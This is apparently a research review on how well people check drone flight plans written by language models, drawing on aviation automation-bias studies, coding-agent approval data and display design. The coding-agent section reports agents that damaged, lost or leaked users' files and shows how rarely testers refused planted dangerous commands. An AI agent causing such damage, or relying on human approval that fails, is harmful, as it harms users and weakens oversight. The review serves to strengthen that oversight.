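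*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives one explanation for both complacency and automation bias. A person has some tendency to rely on automation because of their temperament and their experience with the system. When other work competes for their attention, they shift it away from the raw information they could use to check the automation. They may stop looking at this information, or look at it without processing what it means. Because the automation is usually right, checking less saves effort and has no bad consequences, which encourages the person to check even less. Eventually the automation fails, and the person makes an omission or commission error. Noticing a failure makes people more careful, at least for a while.

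The explanation partly fits the flight-planning records. Pilots with a complete route did give less attention to its individual legs. But those who accepted the eastern route after examining the alternatives had given the problem plenty of time, with no other tasks competing for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey allow that people can look at evidence without processing it, which covers these cases but doesn't explain why the pilots overlooked the storms beside one route and noticed turbulence on the other. Layton and colleagues' account of how the display did or didn't prompt pilots to ask a question is more helpful there.

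Some researchers object to the words "bias" and "complacency". Neville Moray (2003), in *Monitoring, Complacency, Scepticism and Eutactic Behaviour*, argues that someone who monitors a reliable system as often as its failure rate justifies will still miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

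For plan review, this can be put as a simple inequality. A check is worth making when

p × h × L > c

where p is the chance that the plan is faulty, h is the chance that the check finds the fault, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is what the check costs. Suppose that p is 4.3%, the failure rate in Sautenkov and colleagues' simulated missions, and that a check takes five minutes and finds half of the faults. It is then worth making if a fault costs more than about 230 minutes, or just under four hours. A second trip to photograph the missing side of the mast might cost about that much, and a collision would cost far more. If only one plan in 1,000 were faulty, the figure would rise to almost 170 hours. Skipping the check of the photographs might then be sensible, while skipping the check of the height could still be reckless.

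Moray is right that a count of missed faults is, by itself, weak evidence of whether operators behaved reasonably. But his argument doesn't excuse the students who followed an aid when it contradicted gauges they knew to be correct, since they could have read the gauges at a glance. His argument also assumes that operators know how often the system fails. An operator who has flown sixty good plans can't tell whether faults occur once in 100 flights or once in 10,000. The organisation that runs the drones has to decide how much checking each part of the plan deserves, because an individual operator lacks the data.

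### Rozo and Romeo

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a valley between high mountains. The controller offered the pilots a more direct approach to a different runway, and they accepted, which left them little time to prepare. The approach passed a radio beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R.

One of the pilots entered "R" into the flight management computer, which holds the route and steers the aircraft along it. The computer returned a list of beacons, starting with Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 nautical miles away. Rozo, the beacon the pilots wanted, was in the database under its full name, so entering the letter on the chart did not find it. The pilot selected Romeo and executed the change, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains while descending. The pilots eventually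 noticed that they were off course and turned back towards the valley, but the aircraft was still descending and hit a mountain, killing 159 of the 163 people on board.

*Controlled Flight into Terrain*, the accident report by Colombia's civil aviation authority (Aeronáutica Civil, 1996), lists the crew's inadequate planning of the approach and inadequate use of the automation among the probable causes. The airline required pilots to verify a change of course before executing it. The navigation display could have shown them that the new route led off to the east. Earlier, when the captain selected a direct course to Cali, the computer had made the display less useful by removing the points in between, including one that the controller had asked the crew to report passing.

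Like the Cali accident, Fault B begins with a short name that is matched to the wrong place. Cali also shows that a confirmation step backed by a display and a written rule can still fail when people are in a hurry. But one accident can't show how often pilots miss a wrong beacon, and the crew made other errors, such as continuing the descent after losing track of their position. A pilot, not the computer, chose Romeo from a list. A language-model planner that resolves "north mast" without displaying the other candidates gives the operator less chance to notice the ambiguity than that crew had.

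### Advice while the pilot is still thinking

Recent research on pilots has concentrated on diversions, in which a flight has to land at a different airport because of weather, a technical fault or a sick passenger. Much of it comes from a group in Munich. For *Resilience Through Appropriation* (2023), Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed professional pilots and showed them two mock-ups. One ranked possible airports by criteria the pilot had set, and the other unobtrusively pointed out facts the pilot should know. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a 2022 workshop paper by Storath, Zhang and colleagues, had suggested that pilots prefer the unobtrusive kind.

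The interviewed pilots said they would not blindly trust an AI system, but they also rejected having to review every recommendation it made. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) offers an explanation for this apparent contradiction. A complete recommendation gives the pilot a review task separate from their own reasoning, and the review takes more effort when the decision is more complex.

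A confirmation step for drone plans imposes the duty that these pilots rejected. They were describing their preferences, and people may do a job well even if they dislike it. But people are likely to cut short a task that feels like an interruption, and a designer who assumes a careful review of every plan is relying on work that professional pilots say they don't want to do.

A later experiment, *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), compared finished recommendations with continuous support, which supplies relevant information throughout the flight, in a study of 32 professional pilots making diversion decisions. A pilot given a recommendation reasons backwards from the proposed airport to the facts that might justify it, while continuous support lets the pilot reason forwards from the facts to a choice. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the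 system, and they decided faster when they had both kinds of help. The benefit was not guaranteed, because the forward reasoning could break down.

This agrees with what Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded about early suggestions 27 years before. It adds that the computer can still make a recommendation, provided that the pilot has already begun to understand the situation when it arrives. In a drone system, the software could display the mast, its height and the ground around it while the operator is still writing the request. The operator would then have a reason to expect a circle well above 40 m from the takeoff point. Nobody appears to have tested this with drone plans, and thinking more widely or deciding faster does not guarantee that a person will catch a faulty plan.

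A small NASA study suggests that people would be most willing to rely on the computer when a task is very hard and time is short. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues asked four dispatchers and two pilots to reroute aircraft with a program that ranks diversion airports. In one condition, the program also showed the factors behind its ranking, such as distance and medical facilities, and let users change their weights. In that condition, participants gave an average rating of 5.7, on a scale from 1 to 9, to the statement that they would rely on the recommendation without hesitation. For a very hard task with little time, the average was 8.0.

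The difference is unsurprising, but it is a problem because a planner is most likely to miss something on hard tasks, when the person has the least opportunity to notice. An operator who uses DJI's route generation in an emergency would be in that position. The participants were also more confident in their own choices when they could see the factors and adjust the weights, with an average rating of 7.8 compared with 6.3. These ratings come from six people, and a preview can make operators more confident in a decision without improving it.

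### From the cockpit to drone approval

The finding that transfers best to drones is that people judge a finished route differently from one they build themselves, because building it makes them look at details. This depends on ordinary features of planning with a map, so there is no obvious reason it would be limited to pilots in a cockpit. It applies most clearly to the parts of a drone plan that the operator never mentioned. An operator who asks for the north mast at 40 m has thought about the mast and the height before seeing the plan, but probably not about the return height or the waypoint where the camera stops, so the planner's values for those settings are the first ones they see.

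The two groups differ sharply in training. Layton and colleagues found no apparent relation between a pilot's experience and their performance, but all of their pilots were highly experienced, so the finding doesn't show how beginners would perform. Pilots needed to know that Texas thunderstorms grow quickly to reject the eastern route, though knowing this wasn't sufficient. Operators similarly need to understand altitude references to catch fault A, so untrained operators would probably do worse than the pilots on faults like this. They may do just as well with fault B if they know the site, since recognising a familiar mast takes no aviation training.

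At least for planned work, a drone operator has more time to check a plan than a pilot in flight, because the drone is still on the ground. In the third problem, one pilot said he would have preferred to wait for the weather to clear, but the aircraft was already flying. The crew at Cali had to keep flying while they sorted out their route. The operator loses this advantage in an emergency launch, and an employer can easily remove it by expecting forty approvals in a morning.

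An airline flight also has two pilots in the cockpit and a dispatcher following it from the ground. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports that a team of dispatchers guides most of Alaska Airlines' roughly 1,500 flights a day. Many drone operators work alone, as the pilots in the route experiment did, so in this respect the experiment resembles drone work more than airline operations do. A second person does not guarantee that errors are caught, as the Cali crash shows, and crews in later simulator studies also made automation-related errors.

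The frequency of faults is the hardest difference to allow for. The pilots in the route experiment met one bad proposal in four problems. They had only a single session to get used to the program, and they probably took more care than usual because researchers were listening to everything they said. If a drone planner fails at the 4.3% rate of the simulated missions, its operator will meet a faulty plan about once in 23 flights, and with a better planner it could be once in several hundred. Parasuraman and Manzey's account predicts that checking will weaken over such long runs of good plans, so the share of pilots who accepted the eastern route, four in ten, may understate the problem. On the other hand, an operator who works with one planner for months can learn its habitual mistakes, such as confusing altitude references, and look for them, which the pilots could not do because they saw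 the program fail only once.

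## How carefully people check drone plans and language-model plans

The cockpit experiments tested people on proposals from conventional software. A comparable drone experiment would give operators flight plans written by a language model, some with faults that the researchers planted. It would measure the hit rate, the share of faulty plans that operators reject or correct, and the false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans that they wrongly reject. No published drone study appears to report either number. Several studies have paired people with language-model planners, but their results are not evidence that operators catch errors.

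### What the LLM-CRF trial measured

Ji and colleagues tested their search planner, LLM-CRF, with ten operators: three experts, four with intermediate experience and three novices. At each of ten simulated disaster sites, one drone had to map the obstacles, a second to look for survivors and a third to relay radio signals. A mission failed if a drone hit an obstacle, strayed out of radio range or entered a zone of strong wind. Every operator attempted every site with each of four methods, for 400 missions in total.

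| Method | Successful missions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 1,295 s |
| Language model without LLM-CRF's background knowledge and examples | 11% | 393 s |
| LLM-CRF, first plan flown without human feedback | 62% | 387 s |
| LLM-CRF with human feedback | 94% | 463 s |

In the last two rows, 38 missions in 100 failed without feedback and six in 100 failed with it. This does not necessarily mean that operators caught 32 of 38 faulty plans, or 84%.

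Half of the 38 missions failed because a drone flew into a wind zone, and wind zones appeared at random places only after the first 60 seconds. A plan that leads through one isn't wrong when it is written, so an operator can't find the problem by reading the plan more carefully. As an example of useful feedback, Ji and colleagues describe an operator who gets a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest quadrant. This operator is adding information that the planner didn't have, which is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it takes a different skill from noticing that a circle around a mast is 25 m too low.

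The other 19 failures were closer to plan errors. In 12, the relay drone was badly positioned and the radio link broke, and in seven the route through the obstacles was faulty. Only six missions failed with feedback, so if the planner made the same mistakes both times, operators must have dealt with at least 13 of these 19 errors. But this isn't evidence of careful checking, because Ji and colleagues don't report how many sound plans the operators rejected. The 97% success rate for replanning doesn't show careful checking either. If it means that the mission succeeded after replanning, an operator who rejected every plan unread and gave a plausible reason might have reached 97%, which is better than the operators actually did.

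Practice may have helped too. Each operator used all four methods on the same ten sites, and Ji and colleagues don't report the order. An operator who had already programmed a route around a site's obstacles would have a good idea of what the plan for that site should look like.

The advantage over programming by hand is also less certain than it looks. Even if all the missions were independent, a gap at least as wide as that between 94% and 87% would occur by chance about 15% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. And most operators would otherwise plan a flight by marking waypoints on a map, which is probably easier than writing a Python program.

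The workload figures contradict each other. Operators rated their effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100. The results table gives an average of 42.8 without feedback and 28.3 with it, which would mean that reviewing plans made the job easier. In the text, Ji and colleagues describe a rise from 28.3 to 42.8 when operators gave feedback, which is more plausible because reviewing adds work. They also describe the fall from 71.2 for manual programming to 28.3 as 42.9%, but it is 42.9 points, or 60%. Neither set of figures measures how well operators checked the plans, since an operator who approves every plan at a glance would also report a light workload.

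The six failures with human confirmation may also contradict Ji and colleagues' claim that confirmation completely removes the risk of model errors during execution. The researchers don't give the causes of the failures, so wind might explain all six. But if even one mission failed because the relay drone was in the wrong place, the drones carried out a model's error that a person had approved.

### Errors that no operator had to find

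Sautenkov and colleagues make no such claim for UAV-SwarmAgent, which they tested without human operators. Their simulated missions are useful mainly as a sample of the errors a reviewer would face. Only five of the 11 failures, or 2% of all missions, were errors in the plan, which had no waypoint near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its image-recognition model didn't report it, so a reviewer couldn't have prevented these failures before takeoff.

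The true rate of faulty plans is probably higher than 2%, because Sautenkov and colleagues counted a mission as successful if at least one reported picture showed the incident. Suppose a village has ten houses, one of them on fire, and the planner skips three. The mission can still succeed if the burning house is among the other seven. An operator who reviews the waypoints should object to this plan wherever the fire turns out to be.

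The failure rate also varied by type of incident. With three drones, the system located every wildfire and oil spill in 30 missions but missed four of 15 vehicle collisions. These are small numbers, but an operator who had learned to trust the planner on wildfires might be poorly prepared for its mistakes on collisions. Sautenkov and colleagues plan to compare typed requests with manual waypoint planning in a study that measures error detection, planning time and workload.

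Studies that recruited people did not measure how carefully they checked plans. In *Chat with UAV*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people with professional backgrounds in drones or robotics to watch video clips of drones carrying out tasks. Twenty of them compared the researchers' planner with a traditional ground station and preferred the planner in 55 of 100 choices, close to the 50 expected by chance. The other 40 compared it with two older language-model systems and chose it 95 times out of 200, against 65 and 40 for the others. They also judged which system was easiest to use, although they had only watched the clips.

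None of the 60 viewers had a plan to approve or reject. A video of a drone circling the wrong mast can look as smooth as one of a drone circling the right mast, so a viewer's preference between clips is weak evidence of whether they would have caught fault B.

Two studies from 2026 collected people's judgments of language-model systems but did not measure how carefully people check plans. In *FineCog-Nav* (2026), 69 participants rated trajectories produced by four language-model navigation systems. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), seven participants monitored a simulated mission with and without an AI assistant, and the researchers asked about workload, confidence and the clarity of the assistant's messages. Han and colleagues list human governance among the unsolved problems in their survey of the field.

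### The Orlando drone show

Accident investigations can reveal errors that a crew missed, even without an experiment. On 21 December 2024, several drones fell during a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One hit a child in the face and chest and seriously injured him, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates aviation accidents. No language model wrote the flight plans for this show.

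DroneXL (2025) describes two errors that the NTSB found. A file with essential flight-path information had not properly reached several of the 500 drones, and the show's position was off by 7 degrees. If the second error only rotated the show, a drone 100 m from the centre of rotation would have been about 12 m from its intended place. iHeart's *NTSB Out With Report On Orlando Holiday Drone Crash* (2025) adds that the show was too close to the audience and that the geofence's margin had grown from one metre to five.

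The crew did make preflight checks. According to Fox News, the pilot in command told investigators that these ensured the programming matched on all the show computers and the drones were laid out correctly on the ground. Someone could complete both checks correctly and still not know that a drone in the grid lacked its file. To detect that, the crew would have had to read the data back from each aircraft after the upload. The 7-degree error is more like fault B, because a map showing both the planned show and the audience could have revealed it.

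The findings were preliminary, and one accident doesn't show how often crews miss errors like these. The fairly narrow lesson for a drone operator with a checklist is that matching computers don't prove the aircraft has the right plan. iHeart reports that the show's operator, Sky Elements, proposed more preparation time, more training and an on-call system to verify procedures. Extra time would help only if the crew used it to check the drones' data and the show's position.

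### Trust in plans for everyday tasks

The closest experiment on plans written by a language model used everyday tasks rather than drone flights. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model already old when the study appeared, wrote the plans as numbered steps. Software then turned each main step into a single action. Three of the six plans were flawed.

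For each plan, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome when carried out. About half of them could edit the plan first. Separately, about half had to approve, correct or replace each action before the software continued. The table covers the 127 people who could not edit. Where it shows a range for trust, one figure is for the group that approved each action and the other is for the group that didn't.

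| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result without approvals | Correct result with each action approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed: both in one step | 80–89% | 0% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed: no step to find the full card number | 79–89% | 78% | 72% |
| TV repair | Flawed: the last step matches no available action | 90–97% | 44% | 42% |
| Alarm | Sound | 94–97% | 95% | 89% |
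| Flight booking | Sound | 84–87% | 98% | 91% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 23% |

Between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan. Averaged over the tasks and both groups, participants distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and the same share of the sound ones. If they had rejected every plan they distrusted, they would have done no better than by rejecting plans at random.

This way of scoring is a problem because He and colleagues asked participants about the outcome but judged their answers by an expert rating of the plan. The flawed credit card plan led to a correct result 78% of the time when the software ran it without approvals, so trusting it was often reasonable. The plan for Japan was sound, but the software then picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The flight request mentioned a meeting "next Wednesday" but asked for flights there and back tomorrow,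 and a participant who noticed this and distrusted the plan would count as wrong.

Participants look slightly better when plans are scored by their results, but their distrust still differed very little between plans that failed and plans that worked. They distrusted about 17% of the plans for the currency exchange and the Japan trip, which nearly always failed without approvals, and about 10% of the plans for the alarm and the flights, which nearly always worked.

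The currency plan is the clearest case, because at least 80% of participants trusted it even though it never worked unless someone edited it. A person who compares the plan with the request will find both exchanges there. But both are under one main step, and the software performs only one action per main step, so it buys the euros and never sells the dollars. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial. Fault A is hard to find in the same way, because the error lies in how the autopilot will interpret the number.

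Editing helped only slightly with the currency plan. Between 10% and 13% of participants who could edit ended up with both exchanges. The repair plan got slightly worse on average, and so did all three sound plans, which fell from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on the experts' five-point scale. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but they often changed the wrong thing. A drone operator who feels obliged to improve every plan could likewise move a good waypoint and leave a bad return height unchanged.

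The Japan trip task is the closest to a real confirmation step. The software proposed the wrong itinerary, and participants in one group had to click "Proceed" before it could continue. Their success rate was 23%, compared with 6% when nobody had to approve anything. Approval helped, and this was the only task in which it made a statistically significant difference to the final result. Of the 77% who still ended with a wrong result, some may have gone wrong at the hotel booking that followed, but many must have approved an itinerary that they could have checked against the request.

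It is hard to say how much of this would apply to drone operators. These participants were ordinary internet users, they read text instead of looking at a map, and a mistake cost them at most a bonus of a few pence. An operator who would have to explain a crash has much more reason to look closely. On the other hand, He and colleagues excluded everyone who failed an attention check, so the least careful people are missing from the results. Participants with more experience of language models trusted the system more but were no better at judging its plans.

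Planners have improved a lot since GPT-3.5-turbo, and a current model would probably avoid the mistake in the currency plan. The remaining errors will be rarer, which makes the operator's job safer, but the job won't be easier because those errors will appear in plans that look at least as convincing.

### Approval requests in coding tools

Software developers have the most practice at approving a language model's actions. They use coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer, often after asking permission. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports in which such agents damaged, lost or leaked files, or could have done so. They found that a weakness in the user's review contributed to 105 of them.

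In 80 of these reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do, and a few reports involved both problems. For example, a developer may approve a command that runs an installation script without seeing the script's contents. A better preview alone would not fix the most common failure, which was that nobody checked at all.

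These 105 reports are 36% of the total, but that isn't the rate at which reviews fail, because people post reports when something goes wrong and rarely post about the thousands of harmless commands they correctly approve. Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in one session. A drone operator who approves one plan per flight has much less reason to switch the requests off, unless the system asks separately about every stop.

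Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives approval rates from actual use of the company's coding agent. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and should be approved. To show that people aren't checking, someone has to plant a bad command. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Drone research lacks this kind of seeded-fault test, though Anthropic's study tested commands rather than plans.

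The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people check requests less carefully as they answer more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the same problem earlier. But differences between testers may explain part of the decline. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random, and testers who click quickly may reach the fiftieth request more often.

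Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and the article gives no false-alarm rate for them or for the automatic check. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more than 13.6%, but the rate would have to be far higher to make human approval a dependable barrier.

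The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it let through, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. On this evidence, a person adds almost nothing to software that already checks for the same danger. The same is probably true for some drone faults. Software that compares the route with the terrain and known obstacles may catch fault A more reliably than an operator does. It is less likely to catch fault B, because a circle around the wrong mast can be safe. For that fault, the operator has information that the software lacks, as in Ji and colleagues' example of the weather alert.

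The 39% rejection rate for plans is more encouraging than any result in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where participants distrusted about 13% of the plans they couldn't edit. Developers reading a plan for their own project know what they want and can easily ask for another version. But many may be rejecting sound plans because they prefer a different approach. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved.

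It can be hard to decide what counts as a missed error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people reviewing the work of an agent that operates a computer on the user's behalf missed small errors with important consequences, and that their idea of a correct result often changed as they used the system. One participant saw an error and decided that it was acceptable. A drone operator might likewise accept fault C, which leaves out the fourth side of the mast, if three sides are enough for that day's inspection. The log would record the same approval if the operator had never noticed the fault.

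## What the plan summary should show

An operator can decide whether three sides of a mast are enough only if the preview shows that the plan omits the fourth. In 31 of the coding-agent reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the approval request left out what the command would do. A drone preview usually contains more than that, but it can look complete without showing a fault in the plan.

### Seven displays and three faults

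A preview can restate the plan in words, draw it on a map, plot its height against the terrain, list its settings, print its code, include the planner's reasoning or play a simulated flight. Some systems combine several of these, as LLM-CRF does with a summary, a program and the model's reasoning. The three faulty mast plans would look like this in each display:

| Display | Fault A: circle too low | Fault B: wrong mast | Fault C: one side not photographed |
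|---|---|---|---|
| Restated text | Hidden: "40 m" matches the request | Hidden: "north mast" matches the request | Hidden: "photograph all sides" matches the request |
| Map from above | Hidden: a circle looks the same at any height | Visible to someone who knows the site | Hidden, unless the map marks each photograph |
| Height profile | Plain, if the profile includes the mast | Mostly hidden: the height suits the other mast | Hidden |
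| Settings table | Present as "40 m, relative to takeoff", but the operator has to do the subtraction | Present as coordinates, which few people would recognise | Plain in the list of camera actions, which ends at waypoint 6 of 8 |
| Code | As in the settings table, for someone who reads code | As in the settings table | Visible to someone who follows the camera commands |
| Planner's reasoning | Visible if the planner wrote down where it measured from | Visible if the planner listed both masts | Probably hidden: the planner may not have noticed its slip |
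| Simulated flight | Visible if the simulator contains the hill and the mast | Visible to someone who knows the site, if the scenery is realistic | Hidden, unless the simulator also produces the photographs |

The restated text is the worst of the seven for catching these faults, because every phrase in it matches the request. It is also the quickest to read, so an operator in a hurry may read nothing else.

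A map and a height profile each show information the other leaves out. But a standard profile plots only the terrain directly beneath the route, so it would omit a mast that the drone circles. With fault A, the operator would see the drone's path 15 m above the ground, which is low but not obviously dangerous. The profile should also include a line at the height of the mast's top, 55 m above the takeoff point. The fault would then be hard to miss, because the drone's path would run below that line, at 40 m.

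The map can also show a dot for each photograph. Fault C would then leave the last quarter of the circle without dots, and the operator wouldn't have to compare waypoint numbers in a list. An evaluation of an interface for unmanned vehicles, *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, supports this. It concluded that important details of a task should be visible at the top level, without the operator having to open the task.

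A good simulation could expose all three faults, but it takes time to watch and depends on how accurately it models the site. If it has flat ground and no mast, the drone with fault A flies a circle through empty air and the fault doesn't show.

### Judging height

A three-dimensional view may help, since a flat map hides height. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built one for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a headset and sees a miniature of the site, called a sandtable, with the buildings, waypoints and drones in place. Xu and colleagues cite experts who say that a sandtable greatly reduces the guesswork about elevation compared with a flat map. They also cite earlier research in which combining flat and three-dimensional displays worked well for estimating position, orientation and volume.

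FleetScape has both kinds of display. Xu and colleagues first tried the sandtable as the only workspace, but pilots also needed a stable view from above and a compact list of each drone's status. Six experienced pilots then tested the system with up to 15 drones. The researchers varied the number of drones, not the type of display, so their results don't show whether the sandtable helped pilots judge height, and the evidence here on that question is expert opinion.

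Three-dimensional views on an ordinary screen can also be ambiguous, because a low drone near the viewer can appear at the same spot as a high drone farther away. The operator can rotate the view to tell them apart, or the software can draw a vertical line from each waypoint to the ground. A height profile avoids this problem because one axis shows only height. For a single mast, the profile is probably the better choice. A three-dimensional view may be worth adding where the drone has to fly between buildings or under cables, because a profile drawn along the route leaves out obstacles to the side.

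### Calculating the summary from the final file

Like the rest of the preview, the plan summary should come from the locked plan file, not from the planner's own account of the plan. If the planner writes the summary under fault B, it still has the operator's request and nothing to indicate that it chose the wrong mast, so it will probably write that the drone will circle the north mast. The operator will then see their own request repeated and have no reason to object.

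Software that starts from the file takes the coordinates at the centre of the circle, looks up the nearest mast in the company's records, and prints the mast's name, site and distance from the takeoff point. It doesn't use the request, so it can't repeat the planner's misreading. It also works out the height from the file and the terrain map, and prints "15 m above the ground", whatever height the planner intended.

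This claim is based on reasoning, because no published study appears to have compared a summary written by a planner with one calculated from the plan file.

The calculated summary can still be wrong if its data is wrong. If the company's records swap the two masts' names, the planner and the summary can both use the wrong name. If the terrain model leaves out the hill, the summary will give the wrong height above ground. Where a second source of data exists, the summary should use it instead of the planner's source. Where the software has no data, it should say so, for example by printing "mast height not known", because an operator could take a blank space to mean that there is no problem.

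Fixed sentences with the calculated values filled in are duller but safer than prose written by a language model. A model could make the summary read more smoothly, but it might also shorten "40 m above the takeoff point" to "40 m", and the operator would not know what the height is measured from.

### Adding reasons and doubts to a plan

Besides describing the plan, a summary can include the planner's reasons and uncertainties. Researchers have tested both in simulated missions with unmanned vehicles, where a computer recommends a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. They call a display more "transparent" when it gives more of this information.

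*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which each participant completed 24 missions, eight with each of three displays. For every mission, the computer recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three out of eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report, made the recommendation wrong. The first display contained only the plan. The second added the reasons for it, including the vehicles' speed and capabilities. The third also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

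In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each chose between two vehicles for a search 200 times, with at most 25 seconds per choice. A computer recommended one of the vehicles, but it was wrong a quarter of the time because it had missed or miscalculated a factor such as rain. The less detailed display showed how much weight the computer gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. The more detailed display also showed the computer's scores and the factors it had counted, so a careful reader could find the error on the screen. About half the participants also saw whether the computer was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

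In this field, a "hit" usually means accepting a sound plan. In the table below, a hit means rejecting a faulty plan, and a false alarm means rejecting a sound one. The figures for Mercado and colleagues come from a review, Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. Those for the plan alone were calculated from the increases reported in that review.

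| Experiment | Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Average time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plan only | 55% | 24% | No difference between displays |
| | Plan and reasons | 67% | 13% | |
| | Plan, reasons and doubts | 81% | 11% | |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | Less detail | 72% | 15% | 11.9 s |
| | More detail | 73% | 9% | 10.7 s |
| | Less detail, with confidence | 72% | 13% | 11.4 s |
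| | More detail, with confidence | 73% | 9% | 10.7 s |

In the first experiment, showing reasons and showing doubts each helped people reject faulty plans, without taking extra time or increasing their workload. In the second, more detail helped people accept sound plans but did not change how often they rejected faulty ones. Adding detail would therefore help a company that loses money on needless rejections, but it would not reduce the risk of approving a plan that flies a drone into a mast.

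A difference between the two experiments may explain this. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the computer went wrong because of facts its reasoning did not include, and the supporting information on the display was always accurate. Participants could compare this information with the intelligence report and see the conflict. In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, participants had to find a missing symbol or a wrong number among many correct ones. They chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time when practising without the computer, but only 72% or 73% of the time when it gave bad advice, even though they had practised more by then. The missions with bad advice may have been harder, but the drop fits what happened to the airline pilots who saw a poor route before they had formed their own view.

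Showing uncertainty seems to help when the message refers to something the operator can check, such as fog. An overall confidence rating doesn't identify anything specific to check, and in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment it made no overall difference. Participants did respond to the rating, rejecting 74% of the faulty plans when the computer was "somewhat" confident but only 64% when it was "highly" confident. The gain on the first group of plans offset the loss on the second.

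Those ratings were also more trustworthy than a planner's would be. The researchers had set the computer's advice to be right 90% of the time when it was rated highly confident and 60% of the time when it was rated somewhat confident. With fault B, the planner may give a high confidence rating, which would discourage the operator from looking at the map. Low ratings can mislead people too. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on icing in which confidence ratings made pilots less prone to automation bias, but many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

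Such messages could usefully pair each doubt with the assumption the computer made about it. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers and colleagues, 2016) evaluated an interface that did this, according to Bhaskara. For example, it told the operator that the length of a search was uncertain and that the computer had assumed the missing man would be found quickly. Performance rose when the interface included uncertainty, although people seemed to find it less usable. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) later tested transparency in a simulated defence of a base. Tatasciore and colleagues report that people used the computer's advice more accurately without needing more time. The benefit they mention is that people accepted more of the sound plans.

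For the mast, the equivalent message would be "The request does not specify where the 40 m is measured from. The plan uses the takeoff point." An operator who knows about the hill would then have a specific reason to check the height profile.

### When more information makes people check less

In some experiments, added detail did not help or did harm. In Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could check the computer's advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. With a more transparent display, they checked less often and their decisions were no more accurate. Loft and colleagues regard the drop in checking as a benefit, because people avoided the cost without losing accuracy. The same result would be worrying at a confirmation step, where checking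 is the operator's job.

Loft and colleagues also varied how much money depended on each decision. When more was at stake, people checked more often and rejected more of the bad advice. It might therefore help for a summary to mention the consequences of a mistake, particularly when the drone will fly close to something it could hit.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite a less favourable 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with the computer, lowered the hit rate, and made them worse at telling good advice from bad. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who told participants beforehand how reliable the computer was. More detail improved the hit rate only when people expected the computer to be unreliable. This is discouraging for drone operators, because companies will buy only planners that are right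 most of the time, and the operators will know how reliable they are.

Adding the wrong detail can undo the effect of a useful one. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people decided whether to change a convoy's route on a computer's advice. People accepted fewer bad recommendations when the advice came with a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but the improvement disappeared when the advice also included the time of the fog report.

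People were also poor judges of which version helped them. The group that received only the reason made the fewest wrong acceptances, but it rated the system less usable than the other two groups did. It also trusted the system less than the group with the extra detail did. A company that asks its operators which preview they like best could easily choose one that leads them to accept more plans wrongly.

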